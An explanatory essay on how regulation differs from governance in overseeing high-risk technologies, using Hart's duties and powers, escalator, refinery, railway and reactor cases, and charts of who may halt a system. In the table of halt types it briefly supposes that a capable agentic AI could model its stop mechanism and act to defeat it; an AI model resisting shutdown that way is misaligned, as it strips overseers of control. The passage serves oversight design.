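# The difference between regulation and governance in the oversight of high-risk technologies

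## What regulation and governance mean in oversight

In the oversight of high-risk technologies, regulation means standing rules on conduct and the monitoring and sanctions that back them. Governance means deciding who may use the tools of control, when they may use them, and who reviews that use. High-risk technologies are those whose failures can kill many people or do irreversible damage. They include chemical plants, railways, nuclear reactors, aircraft, experimental drugs and, in the last few years, the most capable AI systems. People often use the two words interchangeably, usually without harm, but the difference matters when something goes wrong and somebody has to act. For example, a chemical plant can comply with every rule about valves and alarms and still have nobody on the night shift with the authority to shut it down.

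### Rules, vetoes and halts

A tool of control is anything that can constrain a technology. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) repeats a somewhat wider definition from scholars of company boards, who define control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action".

The most familiar oversight tool is a rule, such as a speed limit. It applies to every driver on a road at all times, without anyone having to make a decision about a particular car. Police watch for breaches and courts fine offenders, but a driver who doesn't mind the fine can still speed.

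A human veto is the power of a person or body to prevent an action by refusing consent beforehand. For example, if a bank account requires two signatures, no payment can be made until the second holder signs, and she can decline without giving a reason.

A system halt interrupts all or part of a system that is already running. An everyday example is the red button beside an escalator. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) treats this button as the simplest stop mechanism because the hazard is obvious, recognising it takes no expertise, and nobody needs permission to press the button.

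A veto blocks an action before it starts, whereas a halt interrupts one already under way. Refusing a payment leaves the money where it was, but stopping an escalator affects the people standing on it, and Perez points out that an unwarranted stop can injure them. Whoever grants the right to halt therefore has to weigh the harm of stopping as well as the harm of continuing.

Writers on AI do not always distinguish a veto from a halt. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving universities, funders and professional bodies an "institutional veto" over military uses of AI research, which it defines as a formal authority to halt later use or distribution once a credible risk of weaponisation appears. Most of what it proposes is a veto in the ordinary sense, where a committee prevents something by declining a military grant or refusing to sign a licence.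 But to halt a use that is already under way, a committee needs some control over whatever is running, because withholding a signature will not stop it.

A person can also have a veto without the power to stop the system. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human checking the finished parts. A manager can draw this as two systems, with the checker overseeing the machine from outside, or as one system that includes the checker, and they think the choice affects how the firm supervises the line. Either way, a checker who rejects a part vetoes its shipment while the line keeps running. The same can happen with agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out multi-step tasks through tools and accounts with little human supervision. A clerk may have to approve each payment an AI agent proposes but be unable to end the agent's session. Manheim and Homewood also warn that some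 automated systems include a human only to tick a box, with no provision for that person's independent judgement, so not every approval step amounts to a veto.

### Regulation in the scholarly literature

"Regulation" has a reputation for lacking a settled meaning. Definitions range from authoritative rules with some means of securing compliance, to all state efforts to steer the economy, to all mechanisms of social control, including unintended ones. *What is regulation?* (Koop and Lodge, 2015) examined how the word was used in twenty of the most-cited articles in each of six disciplines (business, economics, law, political science, public administration and sociology). Few of the articles defined it, but their usage showed considerable agreement on a prototype in which public bodies intervene intentionally and directly in the economic activities of private ones, through binding standards,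 monitoring and sanctions. The remaining differences did not follow disciplinary lines.

That prototype is close to what oversight needs, but private bodies regulate too. Levi-Faur (2010), in *Regulation & Regulatory Governance*, gives the example of supermarket chains that set contractual standards for food manufacturers worldwide. His definition covers the making, monitoring and enforcement of prescriptive rules by social, business and political actors. It excludes rules that come directly from a legislature or a court. That suits a study of bureaucracies but would be awkward for high-risk technologies, where statutes often impose safety duties directly, so statutory duties should count as regulation here.

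Levi-Faur more usefully remarks that regulation involves the continuous monitoring, assessment and refinement of rules, as opposed to ad hoc action. An order to shut one plant on one afternoon is ad hoc, so it is a different tool from regulation, even if a regulator issues it under a rule. Official vocabulary does not follow this distinction. In European Union law, a "regulation" is one of five forms of legal act, the one that binds directly in every member state, so the EU AI Act is a regulation by title whatever its individual articles do.

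### Governance, a looser word

The scholars who did most to bring regulation and governance into one field treat regulation as part of governance. John Braithwaite, Cary Coglianese and David Levi-Faur founded the journal *Regulation & Governance* and opened its first issue in 2007 with the editorial "Can regulation and governance make a difference?" (*Editors' Introduction*, 2021). A year later, in *Regulatory Capitalism*, Braithwaite (2008) wrote that states provide things, distribute things and regulate, and defined regulation as "that large subset of governance that is about steering the flow of events". On this definition, regulation cannot be an alternative to governance. Steurer (2013), in *Disentangling governance*, nearly reverses this order. He finds "governance" too fuzzy to show who steers whom, and divides it into seven basic types of regulation, four with some degree of government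 involvement and three without.

A second tradition uses "governance" to mean steering without a central state. The British political scientist R. A. W. Rhodes popularised this sense in 1996 by reserving the term for self-organising networks of organisations. Braithwaite notes that for Rhodes and others in this tradition, the informal authority of these networks can replace the formal authority of government as well as supplement it. Gerry Stoker went further in 1998, writing that the essence of governance is its focus on mechanisms that do not depend on the authority and sanctions of government (quoted in Scott, *Regulation in the Age of Governance*). This view is useful for designing oversight, since the people able to stop a dangerous process are often not officials. But the definition is too narrow, because it excludes a minister with a statutory power to ground an aircraft type, a case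 that oversight has to cover.

The definition closest to the allocation sense comes from business schools. Peter Weill and Jeanne Ross of MIT studied how large firms run their information technology. Weill's *Don't Just Lead, Govern* (2004), which draws on data from 256 enterprises in 23 countries, defines IT governance as "specifying the framework for decision rights and accountabilities to encourage desirable behavior". Weill and Ross insisted that managers make the decisions themselves, while governance "determines who systematically makes and contributes to those decisions", in a passage that CIO Wiki's *Weill Ross Framework* reproduces. A summary of their book in the University of Nottingham's *What is ICT Governance?* lists three things a firm has to settle: which decisions must be made, who should make them, and how to make and monitor them.

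This definition needs two changes to apply to dangerous technologies. First, Weill and Ross define the framework's purpose as encouraging desirable behaviour. It is better to drop that purpose so that the term also covers bad allocations of authority, since a reader who has to judge one needs a word for it. Second, they write about a firm arranging its own affairs, but people outside the firm may have the authority to stop a reactor or to review the decision to stop it.

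Some recent work on AI has moved in this direction without referring to Weill and Ross's problem. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) treats AI governance as a question of allocating authority rather than as a catalogue of safety controls. It asks who should hold the decisive right to authorise, delay, escalate or deny a consequential action by an AI system. Its answer is the organisation that deploys the system and bears the consequences, though one can accept the question and reject the answer. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) warns that organisations can accumulate ethics boards, audit systems and reporting procedures while their actual authority over the running of AI systems weakens. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, but the conceptual point does not depend on data, because a board that may only advise has no authority over any system.

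Other current usage draws the distinction differently. In a July 2026 essay for United Nations University, *We Keep Debating AI Law and AI Governance Separately*, Tshilidzi Marwala describes law as setting minimum standards and assigning liability, mostly after harm, and governance as working earlier through values, data procedures and oversight structures. A statute that lets an official stop a machine before it hurts anyone would be hard to classify this way. Under the allocation test, it is governance regardless of its legal form.

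### Duties and powers

An allocation of authority differs from a rule that orders people to do something. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew this distinction in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he argued against the theory that all law consists of orders backed by threats. The theory fits criminal law reasonably well, but it fits poorly with the law of wills, contracts and marriages, and with the laws under which judges try cases and ministers make rules, because these do not order anybody to do anything.

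Hart therefore distinguished two types of rule in the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*. Duty-imposing rules require people to do or refrain from certain acts, whether they wish to or not. Power-conferring rules let people create, change or end duties by doing or saying certain things. In an earlier chapter, *The Variety of Laws*, Hart called power-conferring rules "recipes for creating duties", though he acknowledged that this was somewhat inaccurate.

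The two types differ most clearly when somebody gets something wrong. A person who commits an assault has broken a duty and faces punishment. A person who makes a will with one witness, where the English Wills Act of 1837 required two, has broken no duty and committed no offence, but the will has no legal effect. Hart's example from public office is the English county court, which at the time could hear disputes over the recovery of land with an annual value of up to £100. A judge who made an order about more valuable land committed no offence either. For the sake of public order, the judge's order remained in force until a higher court quashed it. The higher court could do so even if the judge had been right about the facts and the law. *The Variety of Laws* places the fault in the judge's making the order at all, not in its contents. Anyone who reviews a halt can likewise consider whether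 the official had the power to close the plant separately from whether the plant was dangerous.

Hart also argued that duties are not enough. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, he imagines a society that has only duty-imposing rules. Its members cannot settle doubts about what the rules are or change them deliberately, and nobody has the power to determine finally that someone has broken one, so disputes about breaches continue indefinitely. Hart thought this last defect was more serious than the lack of official punishment. Similarly, if a plant had a thick safety manual but nobody with the authority to decide whether the present situation breached it, two engineers could keep disagreeing while the pressure rose.

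A provision regulates to the extent that it imposes ongoing duties on those who build or run a technology, and it governs to the extent that it determines who may decide to use a tool of control and who may overrule that decision.

Suppose a statute on a dangerous machine says that "the system shall have a stop control" and that "the inspector may order it used". The first clause imposes a duty on the operator, who is in breach from the first day if no control is fitted, even if the machine never malfunctions. Fitting one satisfies the clause, even if nobody in the building has the right to use it. The second clause gives the inspector a power, and she does not breach the clause if she never uses it. The clause requires nothing of the operator until she gives the order, when the operator, who was previously free to run the machine, must stop it. If an inspector from the wrong district signs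 the order, she may well have committed no offence, but a court can set the order aside.

Both clauses are needed. The first alone would provide a button without settling who should press it, a gap that the EU AI Act's "stop button" provision has made topical. Under the second alone, an inspector could give a valid order, but the operator would have no button to press.

Hart's scheme does not fully fit oversight, because his powers are powers to alter duties. A passenger who presses the escalator's stop button alters nobody's duties; she makes a physical change she is permitted to make. Halting authority has to include both the right to carry out a halt and the right to order one, and only the right to order one is a power in Hart's strict sense. The passenger's permission still belongs to governance, because it settles who may use the tool.

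One can also rewrite the second clause as a duty with a condition attached, "if the inspector so orders, the operator shall stop the system". Hans Kelsen and other jurists recast the whole of law this way. *The Variety of Laws* accepts that this is possible but objects that it distorts what the rules are for. Similarly, one could restate the rules of cricket as instructions to the umpire and the scorer, but nobody would learn how to play from them. The rewritten clause is useful to the operator, who needs to know when he must stop the system, but less useful to the inspector, who needs to know whether the decision is hers.

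### Statutes and regulators that do both

A more practical objection is that real laws mix regulation and governance. The same act of parliament will commonly set safety duties, create an agency and give that agency power to order closures. The agency itself is also hard to classify. Levi-Faur describes regulatory agencies as bodies that make rules and may also find facts, monitor, adjudicate and enforce. People call such a body a regulator, yet it is plainly an institution of governance, since somebody allocated its authority to it. If statutes and regulators both belong to both categories, a sceptic may fairly doubt that the distinction is worth drawing.

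The objection fails because the distinction between regulation and governance separates functions, not documents or institutions. A statute can perform both functions, as the invented statute above does, or only one. Some actual statutes perform only one. Perez observes that AI laws in the American states impose duties of reporting, assessment or disclosure but do not confer powers to interrupt a system in operation. A legislator who asked only whether those states regulate AI would be told yes, and would not learn that these powers are missing.

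The same distinction applies to the regulator. The provisions that set up an agency and define its powers are governance, and the standing safety duties it then writes for operators are regulation. Closing a plant is a third category, a halt, which the agency can order only if the founding provisions gave it that authority. An agency's power to close a site therefore doesn't depend on how many rules it has written, and one with very few may be able to close a site within an hour.

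A single sentence of a statute can both impose a duty and allocate authority. For example, "the operator shall shut down the reactor if the pressure passes the limit" imposes a duty that the operator breaches by ignoring it. It also allocates authority by settling who shuts the reactor down and on what evidence. Hart's own theory contains rules of this mixed sort. The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer argues in *Power-Conferring Laws and the Rule of Recognition* that Hart's rule of recognition, the rule by which officials identify what counts as law, both authorises and obliges them to apply its criteria, and that some of Hart's critics go wrong by overlooking one of these two functions.

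So the words "shall" and "may" are only a rough guide to which function a clause performs. A safer test is what happens when someone departs from the clause. It imposes a duty if they face a penalty, and confers a power if their act has no effect or a court can set it aside. The reactor clause clearly imposes a duty, but whether it also confers a power is unclear, because it leaves open whether anyone other than the operator could validly order the shutdown or countermand it.

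## The questions that show who controls a tool

The reactor clause left open who besides the operator could order a shutdown, and who could cancel one. A chart of authority for each tool of control can reveal such gaps. Each chart lists the same questions, with a name or post beside each one. A blank entry, or one with two rival names, shows where people may hesitate or argue in an emergency.

### Perez's four questions

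Half of the questions come from Perez, who argues that stopping a tool is mostly an institutional problem, though the phrase "kill switch" makes it sound like an engineering one. He divides any arrangement for stopping into technical means (which he calls "technical affordances"), halting authority ("interruption authority"), trigger ("epistemic triggers") and standing ("epistemic standing").

The technical means entry covers what people can physically or digitally stop, at what point, how fast, and with what side effects. It should be filled in first because it limits all the other entries. For example, physics determines how long a train takes to brake, and Perez notes that no rule can shorten that time. A speed limit can only make it more likely that the train will have enough time to stop.

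Halting authority covers who may stop what, under which conditions and against whose objection. The trigger is the evidence or signal that justifies stopping. Standing concerns whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting a halt, so it is broader than the legal right to sue. It is easy to confuse with the trigger. If a plant must shut down when gas leaks, the leak is the trigger, but the rule doesn't specify whether a cleaner who smells gas can start the shutdown or whether an engineer must confirm the leak with a meter.

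The same questions apply to a veto, with small changes: who may refuse, what they can refuse, at what stage, on what grounds, and on whose advice. For a standing rule, the chart should show who may issue it, enforce it and grant exceptions.

### Four more questions

A complete chart also needs to show who must act, who can overrule a halt, who permits a restart, and who answers for a wrongful halt or a failure to halt. Perez discusses liability and the conditions for restarting but does not include them in his four components.

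The chart has to record separately who must act, because someone with the power to stop something may have no duty to use it. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, the head of AI and data governance at the software company Adobe says every company should be able to answer who has the authority to stop each of its AI models, whether those people know it is their job, and whether they can use that authority when it conflicts with a colleague's plans. According to the article, ethics officers and governance councils in most companies can flag a problem, recommend and escalate, but the decision belongs to someone whose main job is shipping products. This is one manager's impression and not a survey, but whether people know it is their job is a good question to ask about any oversight arrangement.

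When a decision conflicts with a colleague's plans, the question is who can overrule it. A night supervisor may have an undisputed right to stop a production line, but that right means little if the plant manager can reverse the order by telephone a minute later. Adobe addressed this problem by having its AI steering committee report to the trust and security organisation instead of the product team, so that whoever refuses approval does not work for someone who would gain from granting it.

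Resumption needs its own entry because whoever can restart a system can undo a halt without formally overruling it. Drafters often forget to address resumption. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that fully specified when operation may resume.

The entry on who answers for mistakes has to cover both stopping a machine needlessly and letting it run when it should be stopped. Someone who expects blame only for the first mistake has a reason to delay stopping the machine.

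### The chart for an escalator

Even for an escalator's stop button, some of the answers are less obvious than they look.

| Question | Answer for an escalator stop button |
|---|---|
| What can people stop, and with what side effects? | The whole escalator, at once, with one press. The sudden stop can injure riders. |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present. |
| What evidence is enough? | A visible emergency, such as clothing caught in the steps. |
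| Whose knowledge counts? | Any onlooker's. |
| Who must act? | Station staff, as part of their job. Riders generally have no duty to. |
| Who can overrule the halt? | Nobody, short of restarting the machine. |
| Who permits resumption? | The operator, through its technicians. |
| Who answers for mistakes? | A person who presses without good reason may face a fine, but is hard to identify. Riders who fail to press generally face nothing, though the operator may face a claim. |

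An American industry standard, which the consumer-safety agency CPSC describes as voluntary, calls for a stop button at the top and bottom of each escalator. The international standard that Perez cites requires that a single human action trigger an emergency stop, and that the stop override the machine's other functions. Ordinary stops can be gentler. Washington's escalators had a "glide stop" that brought the steps to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres) so that riders did not pitch forward.

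An escalator can also stop itself. Metro (2008), the Los Angeles transit agency, describes escalators that shut down when someone kicks a side plate or when the combs at either end detect a trapped shoe. The designers have in effect chosen the trigger in advance, so nobody has to decide at the time.

London deals with misuse through its railway byelaws, which forbid anyone to stop an escalator except in an emergency, or to activate any emergency system "without reasonable cause". A breach can bring a fine of up to £1,000 (level 3 on the standard scale). So a London passenger's authority to press the button is an exception to a prohibition. A passenger who reasonably but wrongly thought somebody was trapped would seem to be protected by the "reasonable cause" wording, but less clearly by the emergency exception.

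A penalty works only if someone can identify the offender, which Perez points out is difficult when anyone can press the button. Even people who press it for good reason may never be identified. After a man in a wheelchair fell down an escalator at Washington's Columbia Heights station in 2018 and died, investigators could describe the person who stopped the escalator only as an "unidentified customer" in the report that the city's rail safety commission adopted (WMSC 2019). An injured rider can't easily hold the operator responsible instead. In *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.* (1997), which Perez cites, Maryland's highest court refused to infer from an escalator accident alone that the store had been negligent.

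Washington's transit authority at first tried to prevent misuse of its escalator stop buttons by not advertising them. Officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. The worry was reasonable. A Los Angeles technician told Metro that he had watched on security cameras as children shut down every escalator in a station, and that he and a colleague then had to spend time and money restarting them. But leaving the buttons unadvertised also delays rescue. Washington ordered prominent signs in 1989, only after an escalator had caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. A chart of who may press the button would presumably have listed "anyone" both before and after the signs went up, so it should also note whether people with a right know they have it.

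### Two accidents on one escalator

Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell near the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, outside Boston, and his coat caught in the machinery. Braddish's *Escalator accident* reports that he tried to unzip the coat and pull free, but the fabric tightened around his neck until he collapsed. More than a dozen people walked past him. Perez adds that two of them pulled at him briefly before moving on. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that the first emergency call came roughly 18 minutes after the fall. The escalator kept running until 5:21, when an employee of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, pressed the stop button. McCluskey died ten days later.

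The button was marked, it worked, and anyone could press it. The trigger for using it was clearly met too, at least by the time somebody called 911. Yet the caller did not stop the escalator, and it kept moving for several more minutes. It is not clear why. Some riders may not have noticed the button or may have thought it was for staff, and others may not have understood that the man was choking. In a statement quoted by Braddish, the MBTA later stressed that the public should know that "anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency", so it seems to have suspected that people did not know this.

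Indifference on this scale would be unusual. Perez cites a study of security footage by Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020), which found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The comparison is limited, though, because a fight is easier to recognise than a man lying at the foot of an escalator before dawn.

After the surveillance video became public in May, the MBTA began broadcasting announcements about the stop buttons. On July 31 a woman fell on the same escalator and her clothing caught in it. WHDH (2026) reported that this time the person ahead of her hit the emergency stop. It took about two minutes, by Perez's account, and she escaped with a hand injury.

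The campaign may well have helped, but the February death had also been in the news for weeks by then, and two accidents are too few to separate the effect of the announcements from the chance of who was standing nearby. In Boston, a passenger found and pressed the red button without any campaign when an escalator at Back Bay station ran backwards in 2021 and hurt nine people, according to CBS News' *MBTA Says Inspectors Checked Escalator 3 Weeks Before It Malfunctioned*. Still, the campaign was cheap, and it addressed a gap that a new rule about escalator design would have missed.

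The February death also shows how weak the last entry in the chart can be. Massachusetts, like most American states, places no general duty on passers-by to rescue a stranger, so the riders who walked past broke no such duty. Cambridge Day reported that the state's public utilities department had directed the MBTA to draw up a corrective action plan, but this concerned the MBTA's failure to report the death and its tracking of injuries that later prove fatal. The district attorney's inquiry was still open at the time, and McCluskey's family wanted the MBTA to accept that it had failed him. An operator may pay even when bystanders try to help. Jamaica Plain News (2015) reported that the MBTA agreed to a $500,000 settlement over the death of Helen Jackson, aged 82, whose scarf caught in a people mover at State Street station in 2009 and whom bystanders freed too late. The settlement does not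 establish who was at fault.

### Means, authority and the decision to act

At Davis station in February, people had both the means and the authority to act, but for more than twenty minutes nobody used either. In other cases, the means or the authority is missing. Perez imagines an AI agent that controls a connected oven and lets it overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. If the oven has no mechanical switch, the child can't stop it, even if she wants to and her parents would have allowed it. The advisory councils in the Adobe manager's account lack authority. Their companies can switch a model off, but the councils can't order them to. Perez's study of AI incidents makes much the same distinction between missing capacity and missing authority.

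Each missing element needs a different remedy, so it helps to find out which one is missing before spending money. Announcements would not help the child with the oven, and a second red button at Davis might have gone unused like the first.

Evidence from aviation suggests that turning the permission into a duty may not be enough to make people decide. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing and go around for another attempt when the approach to the runway is unstable. Perez, citing a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project, reports that only about 3% of unstable approaches end that way, even though pilots are trained and have the controls in their hands. The industry responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

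A chart therefore cannot guarantee that people will decide to act. Besides the eight questions, anyone judging an oversight arrangement should ask how often people have used the tool when its trigger was met and, if there is no record, whether they have practised using it.

### Four types of halt

An escalator is an easy case because one button stops all of it and stopping it is generally safe. Perez distinguishes four types of halt by how far a technology departs from these two conditions.

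| Type of halt | Perez's example | What makes stopping difficult | Who may halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Escalator | Very little; bystanders may fail to press, or press needlessly | Anyone present |
| Sequenced | Process plant | An abrupt stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent | Qualified operators; agencies and courts |
| Networked | Railway | Stopping one train affects others on the line | Passengers can raise the alarm; drivers and controllers can also start a halt, and they check passengers' alarms |
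| Distributed | Agentic AI | Stopping one part may leave others running, and the system may work around the halt | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for a part |

A real system can combine several of these types. Perez does not rank plants against railways, since they are difficult in different ways, but he treats agentic AI as the hardest case. Only its momentum makes a train hard to stop, whereas a capable AI agent may be able to model the mechanism meant to stop it and act to defeat it.

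The type of halt affects how much work the chart takes. For a sequenced halt, the entry on technical means has to include the order in which operators shut things down, and giving everyone present a button that cuts all power could be disastrous. A distributed halt needs a separate chart for each place where someone can stop part of the activity. For example, a company that deploys an AI agent may be able to cancel the agent's passwords, but instructions already sent to another firm's servers can still take effect there, so the company also needs an agreement on who contacts that firm.

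## Halts by operators, workers and passengers

Anyone present may stop an escalator because stopping it is generally safe. At a chemical plant or on a train, the people at the scene may be the first to notice danger, but a stop can cause an explosion or strand hundreds of passengers in a tunnel. The law therefore allows some of them to stop the system, while others may only refuse to take part, recommend a halt or raise an alarm.

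### Qualified operators at chemical plants

A running chemical plant holds material that is hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction. If a reaction gives off heat and pumped water cools the vessel, cutting power to the whole building stops the pumps while the reaction continues, and the pressure can rise until the vessel bursts. A plant therefore needs a sequenced shutdown, in which operators first stop the supply of fresh chemicals and keep the cooling on until the reaction has died down.

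Engineers plan the sequence in advance and build much of it into the plant. As Perez describes it, an operator first responds to an alarm. If that fails, sensors and valves automatically bring the plant to a safe state, with relief valves and physical containment as further protection. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also sends the plant towards its safe state. But attackers can reach the software that runs the automatic layer. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, built to reprogram the safety controllers. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

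Plants therefore still need people who can shut them down. The US environmental rule on *Operating procedures* requires a plant's owner to write down the conditions that call for an emergency shutdown and to assign responsibility for it to "qualified operators", a phrase the federal workplace safety rule also uses. An owner who complies has decided before an emergency when the plant must shut down and who has the authority to do it.

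Qualified operators can still misread what is happening. In 2014, alarms in the control room of DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, showed high pressure in some equipment. According to the official investigation, which Perez quotes, the staff blamed a familiar problem with water in the vent pipes. The real cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers.

### The right to refuse dangerous work

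Workers who are not qualified operators have a much weaker right under federal law. In June 1974 a maintenance worker at a Whirlpool appliance factory in Marion, Ohio, fell to his death through a mesh screen. The screen hung about 20 feet (6 metres) above the floor to catch parts that dropped from overhead conveyors. Twelve days later a foreman told two other maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, to work on a section of the old screen. When they refused, the company sent them home without pay for the last six hours of their shift and put written reprimands in their files.

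In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Labor Department regulation that protected refusals of this kind. The worker must reasonably believe that the job poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that there is too little time or opportunity to get the employer to fix the problem or to alert the federal safety agency. Ordinarily a worker can ask for an inspection, and the department can then seek a court order. The Court recognised that this process may be too slow for a worker whose foreman wants the job done immediately.

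Whirlpool objected that the regulation let workers shut down plants, a power Congress had refused to give even to government officials. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that workers could not order the employer to correct the hazard or clear other people from the area. They also risked dismissal or a reprimand if a court later found that they had acted unreasonably or in bad faith. The right therefore lets workers withhold only their own labour. Deemer and Cornwell could not have stopped a third man from stepping onto the screen if the foreman had found one willing to do it.

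### The Chevron fire and California's refinery rule

Many companies give their workers more authority than the law does. Chevron's policy let anyone stop work when an unsafe condition might lead to an accident. On August 6, 2012, a pipe began to leak at the company's refinery in Richmond, California, in the crude unit, which does the first separation of crude oil. Workers stripped insulation from the pipe while the unit kept running, and the pipe then ruptured. The resulting fire endangered 19 workers and led more than 15,000 residents to seek medical attention, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Chevron Refinery Final Report with a Unanimous Vote* (2015).

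The board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015) found that nobody had used stop-work authority to shut the unit down. Some workers felt uneasy and recommended a shutdown, but they left the decision to the managers present. One told investigators that he had given his opinion and then walked away to "let the head operator handle the decisions". Another suggested stopping the job and was told it was an emergency. He did not press the point because he did not want "any flack for stopping the job myself".

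Workers at the same refinery had used the policy successfully when someone skipped a step in a procedure, wore the wrong protective gear or worked in unsafe weather. Each of those stops interrupted only one task, whereas shutting down the crude unit would have meant overriding a group of managers who were already dealing with the leak. It may also have been unclear whether "work" in the policy covered a whole processing unit or only the job at hand.

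California addressed that ambiguity in a rule for petroleum refineries that took effect in October 2017. The text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations requires each refinery to have procedures that guarantee three kinds of authority:

| Who | What they may do | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee, including a contractor's | Refuse to perform a task | Performing it could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm |
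| Any employee, including a contractor's | Recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit | A process safety hazard |
| The qualified operator in charge of the unit | Order a partial or complete shutdown | A process safety hazard |

California's rule lets any employee call for a decision on shutting down a unit, but leaves that decision to someone who knows how to shut it down safely. The Chemical Safety Board had recommended going further and letting workers and their representatives stop any work they perceived as unsafe until the employer resolved the matter or the regulator intervened. California's narrower version makes sense when a shutdown has to follow a sequence, because a contractor who sees a leak may not know which valve to close first.

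Refineries must also document each recommendation and each shutdown. At Richmond in 2012, a manager could ignore a worker's opinion without leaving any trace. A record makes it possible to ask the operator afterwards why the unit kept running. However, the stop-work clauses do not require the operator to follow a recommendation or to give reasons for rejecting it, and they leave open whether a manager may overrule the operator's shutdown order.

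The department is revising the rule in response to a lawsuit by the Western States Petroleum Association, an oil industry group, according to the department's *Notice of Public Hearing*. It held a hearing on the proposed amendments in January 2026. SB 966, a bill of the 2025–26 session, set out the same three powers and gave employers until April 1, 2027 to adopt them, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

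### Danger signals on the railway

When a train breaks down between stations, the next train may hit it. Before radio, crews warned approaching trains with detonators, small explosive charges clipped to the rail that went off under the wheels. Perez found that the 1898 rule book of the Metropolitan Railway in London required the rear guard of a stopped train to walk back along the line, laying detonators, until he had gone at least three-quarters of a mile (1.2 km) or reached a signal box.

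Signalmen worked the fixed signals, but engine drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen could also stop the next train, using the detonators that the rules required them to carry on duty. A driver who ran over a detonator had to stop and then go forward cautiously. If he received no further signal, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

The driver had to treat silence as danger because he could not tell why nobody was signalling. The man who had laid the detonator might have been hidden by fog or still walking along the line. Waiting needlessly lost the driver a few minutes, but wrongly going ahead could cause a collision. Designers of chemical plants use similar reasoning, which works only if there is a safe state to default to, when they make a lost signal trigger the automatic shutdown.

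As trains became faster, the guard had to walk further to give the next driver room to stop, until the walk took too long. Crews now call the signalman by radio or lineside telephone. They can also clip a wire across the two rails. The signalling system then registers a train on that stretch and turns the signals behind it to danger, without the signalman having to agree.

Passengers received less authority to stop trains than railway staff. An act of 1868 gave them a means of communicating with the crew rather than a brake. By 1933 the alarm handle was labelled "to stop train pull handle", with a £5 penalty for improper use. On modern trains, the alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who can keep the train moving to a place where people can get off safely.

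When a passenger sets off the alarm on a London Underground train, the brakes apply automatically if any part of the train is at a platform. Otherwise the train continues to the next station. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014) explains that staff can best deal with an emergency in a station. Tunnels contain live conductor rails, and a train that halts in one may also strand the train behind it. A passenger may smell smoke that the driver doesn't know about, but the driver and the controller know more about where to stop.

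### Holland Park and Clapham Common

On August 25, 2013, smoke from a faulty motor entered a crowded Central Line train at Holland Park. The train had moved about five metres out of the station when a passenger pulled the alarm, and the brakes stopped it within seconds, with most of its cars still at the platform. The doors stayed locked, and over the next three minutes passengers set off six more alarms. About 13 people, including at least two children, climbed out through the gaps between cars before the driver opened the doors, almost four minutes after the train had stopped.

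The driver had spoken to passengers over the alarm's intercom. They shouted that there was a fire, but he thought they meant a fight. He could see someone on the platform pulling at the doors and thought the person was trying to join in. Given what he believed, keeping the doors shut was sensible. Staff at the previous station had already reported a burning smell to the control centre, but nobody told the driver. He called the controller and then walked back through the train to investigate, as the rules required, without making a general announcement. One passenger feared that something had happened to the driver.

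Ten years later, on May 5, 2023, a Northern line train stopped in a similar way while leaving Clapham Common. Passengers had noticed smoke, which probably came from material heating up on a brake component. Two of the six cars were in the tunnel, and the driver could not open the doors at the platform without also opening doors in the tunnel. A station assistant who knew how to open individual doors from outside reached the platform quickly. The assistant wanted to open them but believed the station manager had to give permission first.

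London Underground's rule book allowed staff to open the doors "in an emergency" without an instruction from the driver, but did not define an emergency. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) found no evidence that the assistant knew of this rule. The assistant repeatedly radioed for permission, but the manager was closing the station gates, as the evacuation plan required, and heard only part of one message. Even if the request had got through, the manager would have asked the control centre for authorisation. More than two minutes passed between the assistant's first request and the control centre's instruction to open the doors. By then passengers were smashing windows, and about 100 of the 500 or so on board got out by themselves. A few reported minor injuries.

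At both stations the alarm worked and the train stopped, but someone then had to decide whether to open the doors, and the arrangements for that decision were much worse. The person who could open them at Holland Park had the wrong information, while the person with the right information at Clapham Common did not know they had the authority to act. A chart of halting authority should therefore also cover the minutes after the halt, especially if people are trapped inside.

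London Underground had some warning of this from Holland Park, after which it added a scenario with a suspected fire and escaping passengers to its drivers' training. Eyles (2015), writing for the rail regulator that October, recorded all six of the investigators' recommendations as implemented. London Underground dropped the scenario in 2016, before the Clapham Common driver trained for the job.

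### Captains and reactor operators

A captain cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air, so the power that matters is deciding what to do instead. US aviation rules (14 CFR 91.3) make the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft's operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the captain may depart from the flight rules as far as the emergency demands, without prior approval. The captain must then send the aviation authority a written report if it asks for one.

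The rules for nuclear reactors (10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y)) are stricter. A company may depart from its licence conditions when this is immediately necessary to protect public health and safety and no adequate action within those conditions is immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure first, and the company must notify the regulator within an hour.

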